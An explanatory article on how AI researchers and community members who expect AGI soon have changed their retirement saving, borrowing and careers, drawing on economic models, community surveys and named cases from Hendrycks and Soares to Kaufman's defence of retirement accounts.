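# What people and funds expecting AGI soon have done with their money and careers

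## What would expecting AGI soon imply for saving, borrowing and work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of the people who build or study AI expect it within about ten years. That expectation matters for personal decisions as well as policy, because people who pay into a pension, take out a mortgage or start a doctorate are planning for decades that AGI might change or cut short. Since about 2023, some people who expect AGI soon have publicly described what they did with their savings, debts, shares and jobs as a result.

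A person's forecast of when AGI will arrive is their timeline, ideally a probability for each date. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collect several. One comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. In 2020 her median year was 2050, with a 10% chance before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2100; two years later her median was 2040. Definitions move these numbers a great deal. Machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave a median of about 2059 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, while forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus have, since autumn 2023, put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, according to Andrews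 and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median respondent to the 2022 survey put it at 10%, assuming human-level AI arrives.

The belief that AGI will arrive soon is common among AI-safety researchers, employees of AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good) and readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning where AI risk has long been a topic. These groups overlap, and nobody keeps a list of their members. Some fund managers hold related views and say they chose their funds' holdings because they expect AGI to come sooner, or matter more, than market prices imply.

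### Four futures

How people should use their money depends on what they expect to happen after AGI arrives, as well as when they expect it to arrive. Of two people who both expect AGI in 2031, one may stop paying into her pension while the other doubles her contributions.

If AI kills everyone, money saved for later is useless. A purely selfish person who was sure of this would spend, borrow, delay repayment until after the date she expects it to happen, and skip any training that wouldn't recover its cost by then. Borrowing on these grounds is risky because the debt falls due only if she survives, which is when she most needs to be solvent. A person who thinks she can affect the outcome may also take a pay cut to work on AI safety, or give money away while it can still help, for reasons unrelated to her own consumption.

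If AGI instead makes output enormous and governments or owners spread it around, saving is again pointless, because it moves money from a time when the saver is poorer to one when they are richer. People also have little reason to rush to do everything they want to do in their lifetime if most of it will be cheaper afterwards. It is unclear how the sharing would happen. Halperin, an economist who takes the possibility seriously, said in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that he had no clear picture of a practical redistribution policy, though a universal basic income might not be a crazy idea.

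The implications reverse if wages collapse while capital keeps its value. People would then live on income from the shares, land and machines they own, or on what others give them. Anyone who fears this has reason to save hard, to own assets that AGI makes more valuable, and to earn as much as possible while employers still pay for human work. Long training for an occupation that AI will soon take over is a poor investment. Borrowing to buy shares might pay off very well, but a borrower who loses the salary that pays her mortgage could lose her house.

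Finally, AGI may not arrive within a working life. In that case, the ordinary reasons for saving still hold. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, someone who doesn't save $10,000 at age 30 would have about $55,000 less at 65. An abandoned degree may be as hard to make up as the lost savings.

Most people with short timelines give some weight to each of these futures. Two people who expect AGI at the same time can therefore act in opposite ways, and it is hard to infer a person's timeline from her behaviour unless she also says which future she has in mind.

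### The consumption rule

Economists have a compact way to express the pull of the future on saving:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the yearly return, after inflation, at which a person is indifferent between spending one more dollar now and saving it. Her impatience, ρ, is the return she wants merely for waiting, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Her consumption grows at rate g, and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to her. If γ = 1, consuming 1% more makes a further dollar worth about 1% less to her. Chow and colleagues use the textbook version, known as the Ramsey rule, in which ρ includes extinction risk and 1/σ replaces γ.

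At a return of r, a dollar saved today becomes 1 + r dollars next year. The saver values that future money less than the same amount today because she has to wait for it, may not be alive to spend it, and will be richer by then and need it less. Saving is worthwhile only if the return makes up for all three.

If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, ignoring extinction, growth of 2% a year gives r = 1% + 2% = 3%, so an account that pays 3% is just good enough. If she instead expects growth of 20% a year, her r rises to 21%, and saving at 3% is no longer worthwhile. Her consumption would grow about sixfold in ten years, so she would do better to spend more today, or to borrow at 3% and repay the loan from a much larger income.

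Extinction risk also raises r. A P(doom) of 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is roughly 1% a year and adds one percentage point to r. Even a P(doom) of 50% over the decade adds only about seven points, compared with the 18 that faster growth added. By this arithmetic, expecting to be rich is a stronger reason to stop saving than expecting doom. But this result depends heavily on γ. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5, and growth of 20% then implies an r between 11% and 101%.

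Chow and colleagues discuss several exceptions. People who care only about how they live compared with their neighbours gain nothing from growth that lifts everyone equally, so an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before, and growth gives them no reason to save less. AGI could have the same effect by creating goods so desirable that even very rich people still want more money. In both cases, the risk of human extinction is still a reason to save less.

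### Why a wage earner might save more

The g in the rule is growth in the person's own consumption. National output can grow by 20% a year while a translator or a programmer becomes poorer. Her g is then negative, and the rule implies that she should save more.

Uncertainty also favors saving. Suppose a worker sees an even chance that her consumption will double or halve next year, an average rise of 25%. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, a dollar in the bad year is worth four times as much to her as a dollar in the good one, so she would save a dollar now even if she expected only 81 cents back.

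*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds a reason to save that the simple rule lacks. Households compete for wealth before AI arrives because it can give them a larger share of control over the AI systems, as well as pay for later consumption. In the model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and replaces all human labour on the day it arrives. The pay that workers used to earn then goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and a parameter λ sets how strongly each household's share of that control depends on its wealth on that day. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, while at λ = 1 a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more of the automated labour.

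Maresca used two sets of probabilities for arrival in each year, one based on Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus. With λ = 1, one-year interest rates start at 9.85% on Cotra's dates and 16.34% on the Metaculus dates, against about 3% with no competition. Households at first save around 80% of everything the economy produces. Without the competition, they run down their capital for the first five to twelve years, as the consumption rule predicts. Nobody gains from competing, because all households start out equal and save equally, so they consume less and their shares stay the same.

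Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. His model also assumes that every household shares the same beliefs, whereas believers are in fact a small minority. Their extra saving would therefore meet little competition and might actually buy them a larger share. Because only capital counts towards that share, a believer who could borrow at today's rates would have reason to do so and buy capital with the proceeds, which investors call leverage.

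### What interest rates reveal

If most investors expected explosive growth or extinction and followed the consumption rule, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise long-term interest rates. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They interpreted this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Anyone who believes markets are making that mistake would consider long-term credit cheap.

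The paper's 2026 revision, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite, still makes the claim. At the end of March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He and his co-authors use growth of 30% a year as their benchmark for transformative AI. Under the rule, with the same ρ and γ as above, that growth would mean a real rate of 31%.

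Later work has made low rates much weaker evidence of long timelines. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when Metaculus forecasters moved their estimates of general AI's arrival closer. The simplest version of the rule predicts that rates would rise with good news about AI progress.

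One explanation is that if AI enriches shareholders, while people who live on wages and hold mostly safe bonds expect to lose, the second group will pay more for safe assets, and bond yields will fall even as economic growth speeds up. Maresca builds a similar model in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), and finds a safe interest rate near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This is still theory, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot settle which explanation is right. Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that spending on data centres pushes rates up whatever savers believe, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Neither rising rates nor low rates would therefore prove whether investors expect AGI soon.

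### A benchmark for retirement saving

In 2025 the researcher David Denkenberger proposed a rule of thumb that is much easier to apply than any of these models. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI will *not* have come by the time they plan to retire, and saves that fraction of what they would otherwise save. Someone who puts that chance at 40% and would otherwise save $10,000 a year saves $4,000.

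Denkenberger offered the rule as an unpolished draft, and it is more useful for checking whether people's saving matches their beliefs than as advice. Under the rule, how much to save depends as much on the retirement date as on the timeline. A 60-year-old who plans to retire in five years and sees a 20% chance of transformative AI by then would still save 80% of the normal amount, while a 30-year-old with the same timeline would save far less. The rule justifies saving nothing only for someone certain that transformative AI will arrive before they retire.

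The rule is weakest if wages collapse, because it assumes that savings will hardly matter once transformative AI arrives. Denkenberger acknowledged that a basic income might never come, or might be too small, but he expected savings to grow quickly and living costs to fall. His own initial calculations suggested saving somewhat more than under the rule. He made exceptions for people whose jobs AI may soon automate, because savings are worth more to them, and for people whose contributions are generously matched.

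### Four grades of evidence

Most people's finances are private, which makes it hard to compare what they did with such a benchmark. The strongest evidence comes from filings and transaction records. These include Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large US investment managers list certain US-traded holdings, and documents that record a sale of shares. They show that someone held a position or made a sale, usually with a date and an amount, but seldom the reason.

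First-person statements link an act to a belief about AGI, often with a timeline, as when someone writes that she stopped her pension contributions because of AGI. But readers can rarely check these accounts, and people who did nothing unusual have less reason to write one. Press quotations are weaker evidence because a reporter chose the speaker and cut the answer, often removing the sums and probabilities. Second-hand anecdotes are the weakest. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco were "moving their own human capital" because of these beliefs. He may well have been right, but he named nobody, and listeners can't find out how many people he meant or what they gave up.

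## What do surveys of these communities show?

Halperin's remark about San Francisco gave no count, but the communities' own surveys are fairly informative about how many people in these circles expect AGI soon. The communities have published next to nothing on how many of those people save, borrow or work differently because of it, in LessWrong's case because the question wasn't on its survey.

### The LessWrong census

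Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. The current organiser, who posts as Screwtape, doesn't work for the site. Anyone who sees the link can answer, and 558 people did in 2023. Three quarters of them found the link on LessWrong and most of the rest found it on Discord. Half of all respondents were 29 or younger, and about a quarter were students.

The 2023 census asked by what year AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". This is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but doesn't specify how many of those tasks AI must be able to do. Of the 425 people who answered, a quarter said 2026 or earlier, half said 2030 or earlier, and three quarters said 2035 or earlier. Thirty-one said 2023 or earlier, and Screwtape conceded that people who thought GPT models already qualified had a point about the wording. Excluding those 31 answers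 doesn't change the median.

The census also asks when people expect the singularity, a supposed point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to follow or predict. The median answer was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. Expecting it this soon is fairly new on the site. In 2016, at most a quarter of answers were as early as the 2022 median. Some of that shift may come from a change in who answered, since 3,083 people took part in 2016 and only 186 in 2022.

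The questions about money are much less detailed. The census asked about income, with a median of $60,000 in 2023 and $65,000 in 2024, and about donations to charity over the past year, with medians of $100 and $300. In neither year did it ask about savings, pensions, debt, investments or financial runway (how long someone could live without an income), or whether AI had changed any of these. It asked what job people had and in which field, but not whether AI was the reason. The closest it came to asking about investing was in 2023, when respondents estimated the probability that the Dow Jones share index would be higher in July 2024 than in December 2023. The median estimate was 66%.

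Screwtape ran the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) from December 2025 into January 2026. It began as a copy of the 2024 questions. The changes Screwtape announced beforehand included dropping questions about language model use to limit the survey's length, but nothing about saving. Screwtape hoped to publish an analysis in late January, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's own list, still showed no results post in June 2026. The 2024 results don't include a median year for AGI either, so LessWrong's latest published median dates from late 2023, and that year is now less than four years away.

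### Two larger surveys

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, who used to run the LessWrong census. He emails his annual survey to subscribers, and 5,975 people took the 2025 edition. The respondents are a broader and less committed group. About 13% called themselves LessWrongers or "rationalists" without qualification, and 12% called themselves effective altruists, though many more said "sorta".

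*ACX Survey Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) covers the answers Alexander found most interesting from a much longer questionnaire. It doesn't discuss AI timelines or saving, and the only investment it discusses is cryptocurrency, which 28% of respondents owned. More than half of those owners were purely speculating. People hold cryptocurrency for many reasons, so the 28% figure doesn't measure belief in AGI. Anyone can download the answers of the roughly 5,500 people who agreed to share them.

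The third large survey is the Effective Altruism Survey. Its organisers recruit through public posts such as *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), and about 1,850 people responded to that edition. Its results on causes cover how respondents rank them and how they would divide the movement's resources, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* These rankings are weak evidence of when respondents expect AGI, since someone may put AI risk first because the stakes are high while expecting AGI in 2060.

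The survey also asks about career plans. It seems to cover personal finances less, since one reader of the 2024 results asked whether the next edition would include questions on income and financial stability. Earlier editions did collect some of this information. *Demographics*, an analysis of the survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, draws on data that combine respondents' age and income with the share of income they donated in 2019 and how highly they ranked longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future. People who expect AGI soon might donate differently, but we can't infer when someone expects AGI from their preference for longtermist causes.

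### Denkenberger's polls

In 2025 Denkenberger, who proposed the savings rule, ran several small polls on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reused the two timeline questions from the 2023 LessWrong census and offered voters 21 answers, from 2026 to "never". It also asked when the world would "get crazy", meaning things like disruptive economic growth, unemployment and protests. The median answer to that last question was 2035.

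| | Median year for AI that does experts' intellectual work | Median year for the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, late 2023 | 2030 | 2040 |
| LessWrong census, late 2024 | no published figure | 2040 |
| EA Forum poll, 2025 | 2035 | 2038.5 |

Denkenberger compared his results with LessWrong medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity. Those are exactly the 2023 census figures, so he was probably comparing EA Forum voters in 2025 with LessWrong readers more than a year and a half earlier. The five-year gap on AGI is therefore weak evidence that effective altruists expect it later. The EA Forum voters expected the singularity slightly earlier than the LessWrong readers did. About 15% of the EA Forum voters expected AGI by 2030.

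In another poll, which got 27 votes, Denkenberger asked what people may do with their own money and work. About 26% appeared to think it unacceptable to invest in AI, about 15% to pay for it and about 7% to use it at all. Between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity. This figure is a range because some voters chose points between the labelled answers, which he had to interpret.

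The poll measured what voters approved of, which may differ from what they do. Someone who has no objection to AI shares may not own any, and someone who disapproves of them may own many through a pension fund that tracks the whole market. The same people can also be stricter about policy than about conduct. In a companion poll with 39 votes, 13% wanted AGI never to be built and another 26% wanted some form of immediate pause. Denkenberger noted that he had asked what policy would be *best* but what conduct was *permissible*, which might explain the difference.

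The LessWrong census gives better evidence of the gap between wanting to do something and doing it, though on an unrelated subject. Cryonics is the preservation of a body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. In 2023, 24 respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, while 113 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it. The title of Andy McKenzie's analysis of the same census, listed on LessWrong, describes people's estimates of whether cryonics will succeed as "only weakly associated" with their interest in pursuing it. Financial decisions may differ, since signing up for cryonics takes forms and fees, whereas cancelling a pension contribution may take a few minutes. Still, it would be unwise to infer a community's behaviour from its stated beliefs when the one comparison of this kind showed such a weak association.

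### How much can 27 votes show?

Twenty-six per cent of 27 is seven people, so one different vote would have changed the share to 22% or 30%.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. It treats the voters as a random draw from a larger group, here the users of the EA Forum, and gives a range calculated so that, over many such draws, 95% of the ranges would contain the group's true share. The first step is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one:

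√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.26 × 0.74/27) ≈ 0.084

In the poll, 26% of voters objected to investment in AI, with a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the share of forum users who object is about 13% to 45%, using Wilson's method, which is more reliable in small samples than going 1.96 standard errors either side (about 9% to 42%). Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 300 voters.

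Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for random sampling error and the 27 voters weren't a random sample. They saw the post, cared about the subject and were willing to vote. No formula can correct for an unknown difference between them and the people who scrolled past.

### Comparing timelines with savings

Some respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census reported their timelines, income and giving, but the published results tabulate these separately. Comparing timelines with income or giving would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret, even if the census added a question about pensions.

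The main problem is that age can affect both people's timelines and whether they save. Suppose a survey reaches 100 younger and 100 older people, and 60 of the younger ones and 30 of the older ones have short timelines. Regardless of their timelines, 40% of the younger people and 80% of the older people pay into a pension. Then 48 of the 90 people with short timelines pay in (53%), compared with 72 of the other 110 (65%). Timelines have no effect on saving in this example, but short ones appear to discourage it.

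Income could distort the picture in the other direction, because people who work in AI may have shorter timelines and also higher salaries, and so save more. In 2023, 82 respondents said AI was their field of work or study, but the census didn't separate lab employees from students and academics.

The standard remedy is to compare people of similar age and income, but except for the Astral Codex Ten data, the samples are too small. Only 277 people reported an income in 2023. Dividing them into four age bands and three income bands would leave about 23 people per group on average, fewer than in Denkenberger's poll. The Astral Codex Ten sample is large enough, but to protect respondents' anonymity, Alexander replaced every income above $1 million with $1 million and rounded ages to the nearest ten years, so a 26-year-old just out of graduate school and a 34-year-old with a mortgage both appear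 as 30.

A single forecast year is also too little information to check anyone against Denkenberger's savings rule, which depends on the chance that a person retires before transformative AI arrives. A 29-year-old whose median is 2030 might put that chance at 5% or 40%, depending on how likely she thinks it is that progress stalls, and the rule would have her save eight times as much at 40% as at 5%. A useful survey would have to record that probability and what people saved before and after they came to hold it.

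### Who answers?

Self-selection affects the large surveys too. When the number of LessWrong respondents halved between 2023 and 2024, the share who had taken an earlier census rose from 31% to 52%, presumably because casual readers stopped responding while regulars continued. In 2024, 27% of respondents said they had written a post that the site tagged as front-page, a share that Screwtape refused to believe was true of LessWrong's users in general. If long-standing members also have shorter timelines, the census median will be too early for the site as a whole. The direction of the bias is a guess, though, because nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think.

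The surveys of effective altruists have the same weakness. *EA Survey 2019 Series* acknowledges that its respondents weren't a random sample of all effective altruists, and Rethink Priorities describe high rates of non-response that probably vary between groups. How engaged the respondents are may matter a good deal. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, from a separate project, disputes the idea that highly engaged members favour longtermist causes while less engaged members favour nearer-term ones, but its sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged members.

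Timeline polls also leave out people who reject the question. One commenter on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far less than 1 in 10,000, but had no idea how to choose a median year and so couldn't answer. Because sceptics of that kind don't answer, their views don't move the median later.

The wording of a question can affect survey results as much as who responds. The 2023 LessWrong census asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, but the question's heading and text conflicted, with one asking for the chance of the catastrophe and the other for the chance of avoiding it. The median answer was 65% that year and 30% in 2024, after Screwtape corrected the question. Denkenberger found similar confusion over P(doom). About 80% of his 21 voters didn't count humanity's loss of control over its future as doom if people survived.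 The median probability of mass loss of life was 15%, from only 12 votes.

Despite these faults, surveys reach people who never write about themselves in public, and who can differ a great deal from those who do. Alexander's comment section gave him the impression that his readers wanted harsh punishment for crime, but in an Astral Codex Ten survey, 86% of them wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Forum threads about retirement saving could mislead in the same way, and no one has yet surveyed the silent readers to check.

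## Who has stopped saving for retirement, and who has not?

There is no survey on retirement saving, so the evidence comes from people who raised the subject themselves or whom a reporter asked. Most of them said only a sentence or two about it. "Stopped saving for retirement" can also mean different things. One person saves nothing, another saves as much as before but in an account she can withdraw from at any time, and a third contributes only the minimum her employer's scheme allows.

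### A remark at a London party

In summer 2022, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) told another guest at a London party that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, despite the government's incentives. He said they all doubted they would need it. The guest retold this in an essay on the EA Forum in early 2024, though according to its title, nobody at the organisation pays into a pension at all.

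The title overstates what the researcher said. British employers must enrol most staff in a pension, and the usual legal minimum contribution is 8% of a band of earnings, including the employer's share. Workers can opt out, but someone who stays in and contributes only the minimum is still saving for retirement.

Even the weaker claim is a second-hand anecdote. The researcher was describing his colleagues' finances, and the essay's author wrote it down well over a year later, warned that their memory was "so so", and named neither the researcher nor the organisation. In the weeks after hearing this, the author wondered whether to pay less into their own pension. In June 2023 they wondered again whether paying in was a waste of money, but they never wrote that they had changed anything.

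Several readers replied with what they did themselves, which is better evidence. Two said they still paid into a pension. A third regretted any money they had put into superannuation, Australia's pension system, but didn't say whether they had stopped contributing. This reader had just seen Google's Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI's video generator Sora, and said the late end of their AGI forecast had moved closer, by more than their median date had moved. Denkenberger's savings rule depends on the late end because it uses the chance that transformative AI arrives only after a person retires.

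### What forum users said they changed

In another EA Forum thread, from around the end of 2022, people described how shorter timelines had affected their lives. One respondent had opted out of workplace pension schemes. Another had previously aimed to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30% to 50%, because they saw some chance of transformative AI within ten years and found it hard to imagine that their savings rate would matter if it came.

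A third respondent's timeline had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, which they compared to a terminal diagnosis. They were still saving for retirement, but spent more freely on quality of life, threw more parties and gave only to charities that work on existential risk. A fourth reported "medium-sized changes" to savings, career and health but gave no details.

These accounts are mostly anonymous and describe partial changes. The person who cut their savings rate to 30% was still saving far more than most households.

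### Keeping money within reach

The first prominent named case dates from May 2023, when Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He was then in his late 20s and wasn't paying into his 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account. He thought there was a substantial chance of catastrophe over a longer period, and he would want to have access to his money in an AI-enabled war or other disaster.

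Hendrycks was planning for a catastrophe he might survive, since people who expect to die have no use for accessible savings. He told the reporter nothing that suggests he saved less in total.

The same report describes Sharon Korinek, who used to do the work of a chief financial officer, and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI. They decided to take an extra, very expensive holiday that year, although she described herself as frugal by habit. They could afford it partly because they weren't saving for college. Their children were eight and six, and the couple thought it absurd to open a 529 plan, a tax-favoured American account for education costs, when they expected AI to become smarter than most humans.

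The older child would reach 18 in about 2033, so the Korineks were forecasting the following ten to twelve years. Even if the forecast proved right, a 529 plan would have cost them little, because a family that spends the money on something else owes income tax and a 10% penalty only on the growth. Marketplace noted that everyone it interviewed admitted they might be wrong, including Joshua Clymer, who had taken a gap year from Columbia University and doubted he would return.

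### Soares, Hendrycks and Bricken

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation in Berkeley, is the clearest case of someone who doesn't save because he expects extinction. Wong (2025) reported in The Atlantic, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that Soares had given up saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

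Wong also spoke to Hendrycks, who gave a different reason. Hendrycks expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a retirement fund, if people were still around. His main point was that he wouldn't need savings. Tangermann, summarising Wong's reporting in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, wrote instead that Hendrycks, too, expected humanity to be gone by then.

Soares gave more detail in October 2026, in an interview with The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes him as saying that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into the 401(k) from his time at Google for a decade. The first statement is more informative, because employees can't keep paying into a former employer's plan anyway. In 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above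 50%, but he had decided to stop saving about ten years earlier, before the language models that shortened most other people's timelines.

Another case is Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarizes a 2025 Business Insider report. He found it hard to imagine money sitting in an account until he was 60, when everything would look completely different. He may have been expecting abundance or catastrophe, or may simply have been unsure what would happen. His exact words may have changed, because Holistic News relied on Business Insider's report and its English article is a version of a Polish one.

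### Six researchers, late 2026

In November 2026, Business Insider published the closest thing to a comparison. It asked six AI-safety experts for their risk estimates and what they did with their money. Four of the six were still saving or had left their financial plans unchanged. Mint summarised the answers in *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*

| Person | Stated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
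|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Continues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Does no planning |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped |
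| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Covid-scale catastrophe quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

Yampolskiy has the highest P(doom) of the six and still saves. A Greek summary, Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), adds that he makes the maximum retirement contributions and avoids luxury purchases. He argued that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, in which he would rather not be poor. A much stronger argument for saving is that his estimate covers a whole century. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7% a year, and humanity would have a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years.

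Gleave saves more because he expects AI to eliminate jobs, so he may not be able to count on a salary later. He has invested part of the money in companies that supply the AI industry. Mowshowitz keeps planning for retirement partly for his family's security and for peace of mind.

It is unclear whether Krueger has stopped saving for retirement, despite what headlines suggest. A Swedish summary, Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, says that he spends no time planning his retirement, but someone who ignores their pension may still have an employer paying into it. He also chose not to have children, which for most people would be a far larger financial decision than a pension contribution.

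Business Insider chose all six and warned that they may not represent AI researchers generally. But the comparison shows that some people with a high P(doom) keep saving for retirement.

### The case for continuing

Jeff Kaufman, who works on systems that detect new pathogens, argued for retirement accounts in a LessWrong post in early 2024. He had met people who kept their savings in ordinary accounts because they expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Kaufman thought this was often a mistake, at least in the United States. He argued that people were likely enough to want money in old age that they should plan for it, and that retirement accounts were less restrictive and better protected than they assumed.

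Retirement accounts have protections that matter most to someone who fears losing her job to AI. American bankruptcy law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in these accounts. Creditors who win a lawsuit generally can't take a 401(k), and means tests for public benefits usually exclude retirement accounts but count ordinary savings.

Kaufman himself saves for retirement. In another post he wrote that AI might seriously change society within two to five years, and that he took this into account at work but mostly ignored it in his private life. He still bought solar panels, booked dance gigs a year ahead and raised his children for a world much like that of the recent past. He argued that his private choices will hardly matter if everyone ends up rich or dead. He thinks they matter most if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, so he plans for that case.

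Some of his readers weren't persuaded. One pointed out that people who stop saving can start again. He mentioned a story that researchers at RAND, an American think tank that studied nuclear war, stopped saving for retirement in the 1940s and 1950s because they expected such a war. If the story is true, he argued, the researchers had well-paid skills, could resume saving once the danger looked smaller, and would have invested during a long boom. He argued that people worried about AI would similarly learn a great deal within five to ten years.

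Someone who would otherwise save $10,000 a year and earn 5% after inflation will have about $250,000 less at 65 if she skips the five years from age 30 to 34. She could make that up by saving around $3,600 a year more from 35 to 64, ignoring tax and any employer contributions she missed. A well-paid programmer who keeps her job can afford that. But if she loses her job to AI during the pause, she will have neither the savings nor a salary from which to catch up.

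Another commenter argued that only someone very confident of doom or utopia should change their spending much. The commenter said that anyone who sees a significant chance that AI progress stalls should save almost as much as before, since they would otherwise be much poorer than they are now if it did.

The LessWrong post *Rational retirement plans* takes the opposite view, arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and that money put aside for longer than that will return almost nothing, whether the outcome is good or bad. It omits the possibility that wages collapse and nobody shares the gains, which is Gleave's reason for saving more. One reader replied that they were unsure how likely the various futures were, but gave most weight to wanting a sense of normalcy. Like Mowshowitz's peace of mind, normalcy is a benefit people get now from saving, even if they never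 spend the money.

### Getting the money out early

Much of the disagreement with Kaufman was about how hard it is to empty a retirement account before the normal age of 59½ in the United States. The difficulty depends on the type of account. With a *traditional* 401(k), the saver pays no income tax on what she puts in but pays it on everything she takes out. With a *Roth* 401(k), she pays income tax on what she puts in and can later withdraw that money and its growth tax-free. An individual retirement account (IRA) comes in the same two types but doesn't depend on an employer.

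A saver who needs the money early generally owes income tax on any part she hasn't yet paid tax on, plus a 10% penalty. There are several ways to reduce this:

- She can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and withdraw her own contributions without tax or penalty, leaving the growth inside.
- She can convert a traditional account into a Roth IRA, pay income tax on the amount converted, wait five years and then withdraw that amount without a penalty.
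- She can take a fixed series of payments spread over her life expectancy. This avoids the penalty, but if she breaks the schedule she may owe it after all.
- She can take up to $10,000 from an IRA towards a first home without the penalty.

She can also withdraw the money early and pay the penalty. If her employer adds more than about 11% to each contribution to a traditional account, she comes out ahead even if she withdraws everything immediately, provided she has already earned the right to keep the employer's money. But some plans don't allow withdrawals until she leaves the job.

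One commenter on Kaufman's post called his use of the Roth account as the main example catastrophically wrong for people with short timelines. Kaufman had written that savers could withdraw the growth tax-free after five years through the fixed payments, but savers under 59½ avoid only the penalty and still owe income tax on the growth. The payments are also slow, so someone on a 40-year schedule who expects the world to change completely in ten years could withdraw only a minority of her money by then.

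The commenter calculated that a saver in the top federal tax bracket who withdrew her Roth growth early would lose 47% of it to income tax and the penalty. In an ordinary account she would pay at most 23.8% on the same growth, so she would keep at least 44% more of it. The problem is worst for people who have made large gains on AI shares, because most of their account is growth.

Kaufman answered with an example in which someone earns $100,000 before tax and invests it. The investment doubles, then grows by another 30% over five years, after which she wants $152,000 in cash. She pays 24% tax on income and 15% on investment gains.

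| Account | Left over after she takes out $152,000 |
|---|---|
| Traditional 401(k), converted to a Roth IRA five years earlier | $46,000 |
| Ordinary investment account | $30,000 (Kaufman's figure was $19,000) |
| Roth 401(k) | about $7,000 |

Kaufman's figure for the ordinary account is too low because he taxed everything the saver sold, when she owes tax only on the gain. He concluded that the Roth account was only slightly worse than the ordinary one in a scenario chosen to make the Roth look bad, but correcting the tax widens the gap from $12,000 to about $23,000. The traditional account is still best, but only if she sees the need for cash five years ahead. He acknowledged that much depends on how likely a saver is to get that warning.

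The commenter who objected now preferred traditional contributions to Roth ones, but he didn't oppose retirement saving. He was 41, thought an explosion in AI capabilities would probably come well before he turned 59½, and treated his Roth balances as insurance in case AI progress collapsed. Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, expected to need his money within about three years because he put the chance of AGI by then at around 50%. He planned to give large parts of it away if AGI came. Kaufman had already excluded money that people expect to need soon, so he and the OpenAI employee didn't disagree much about what to do.

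### Everyday spending

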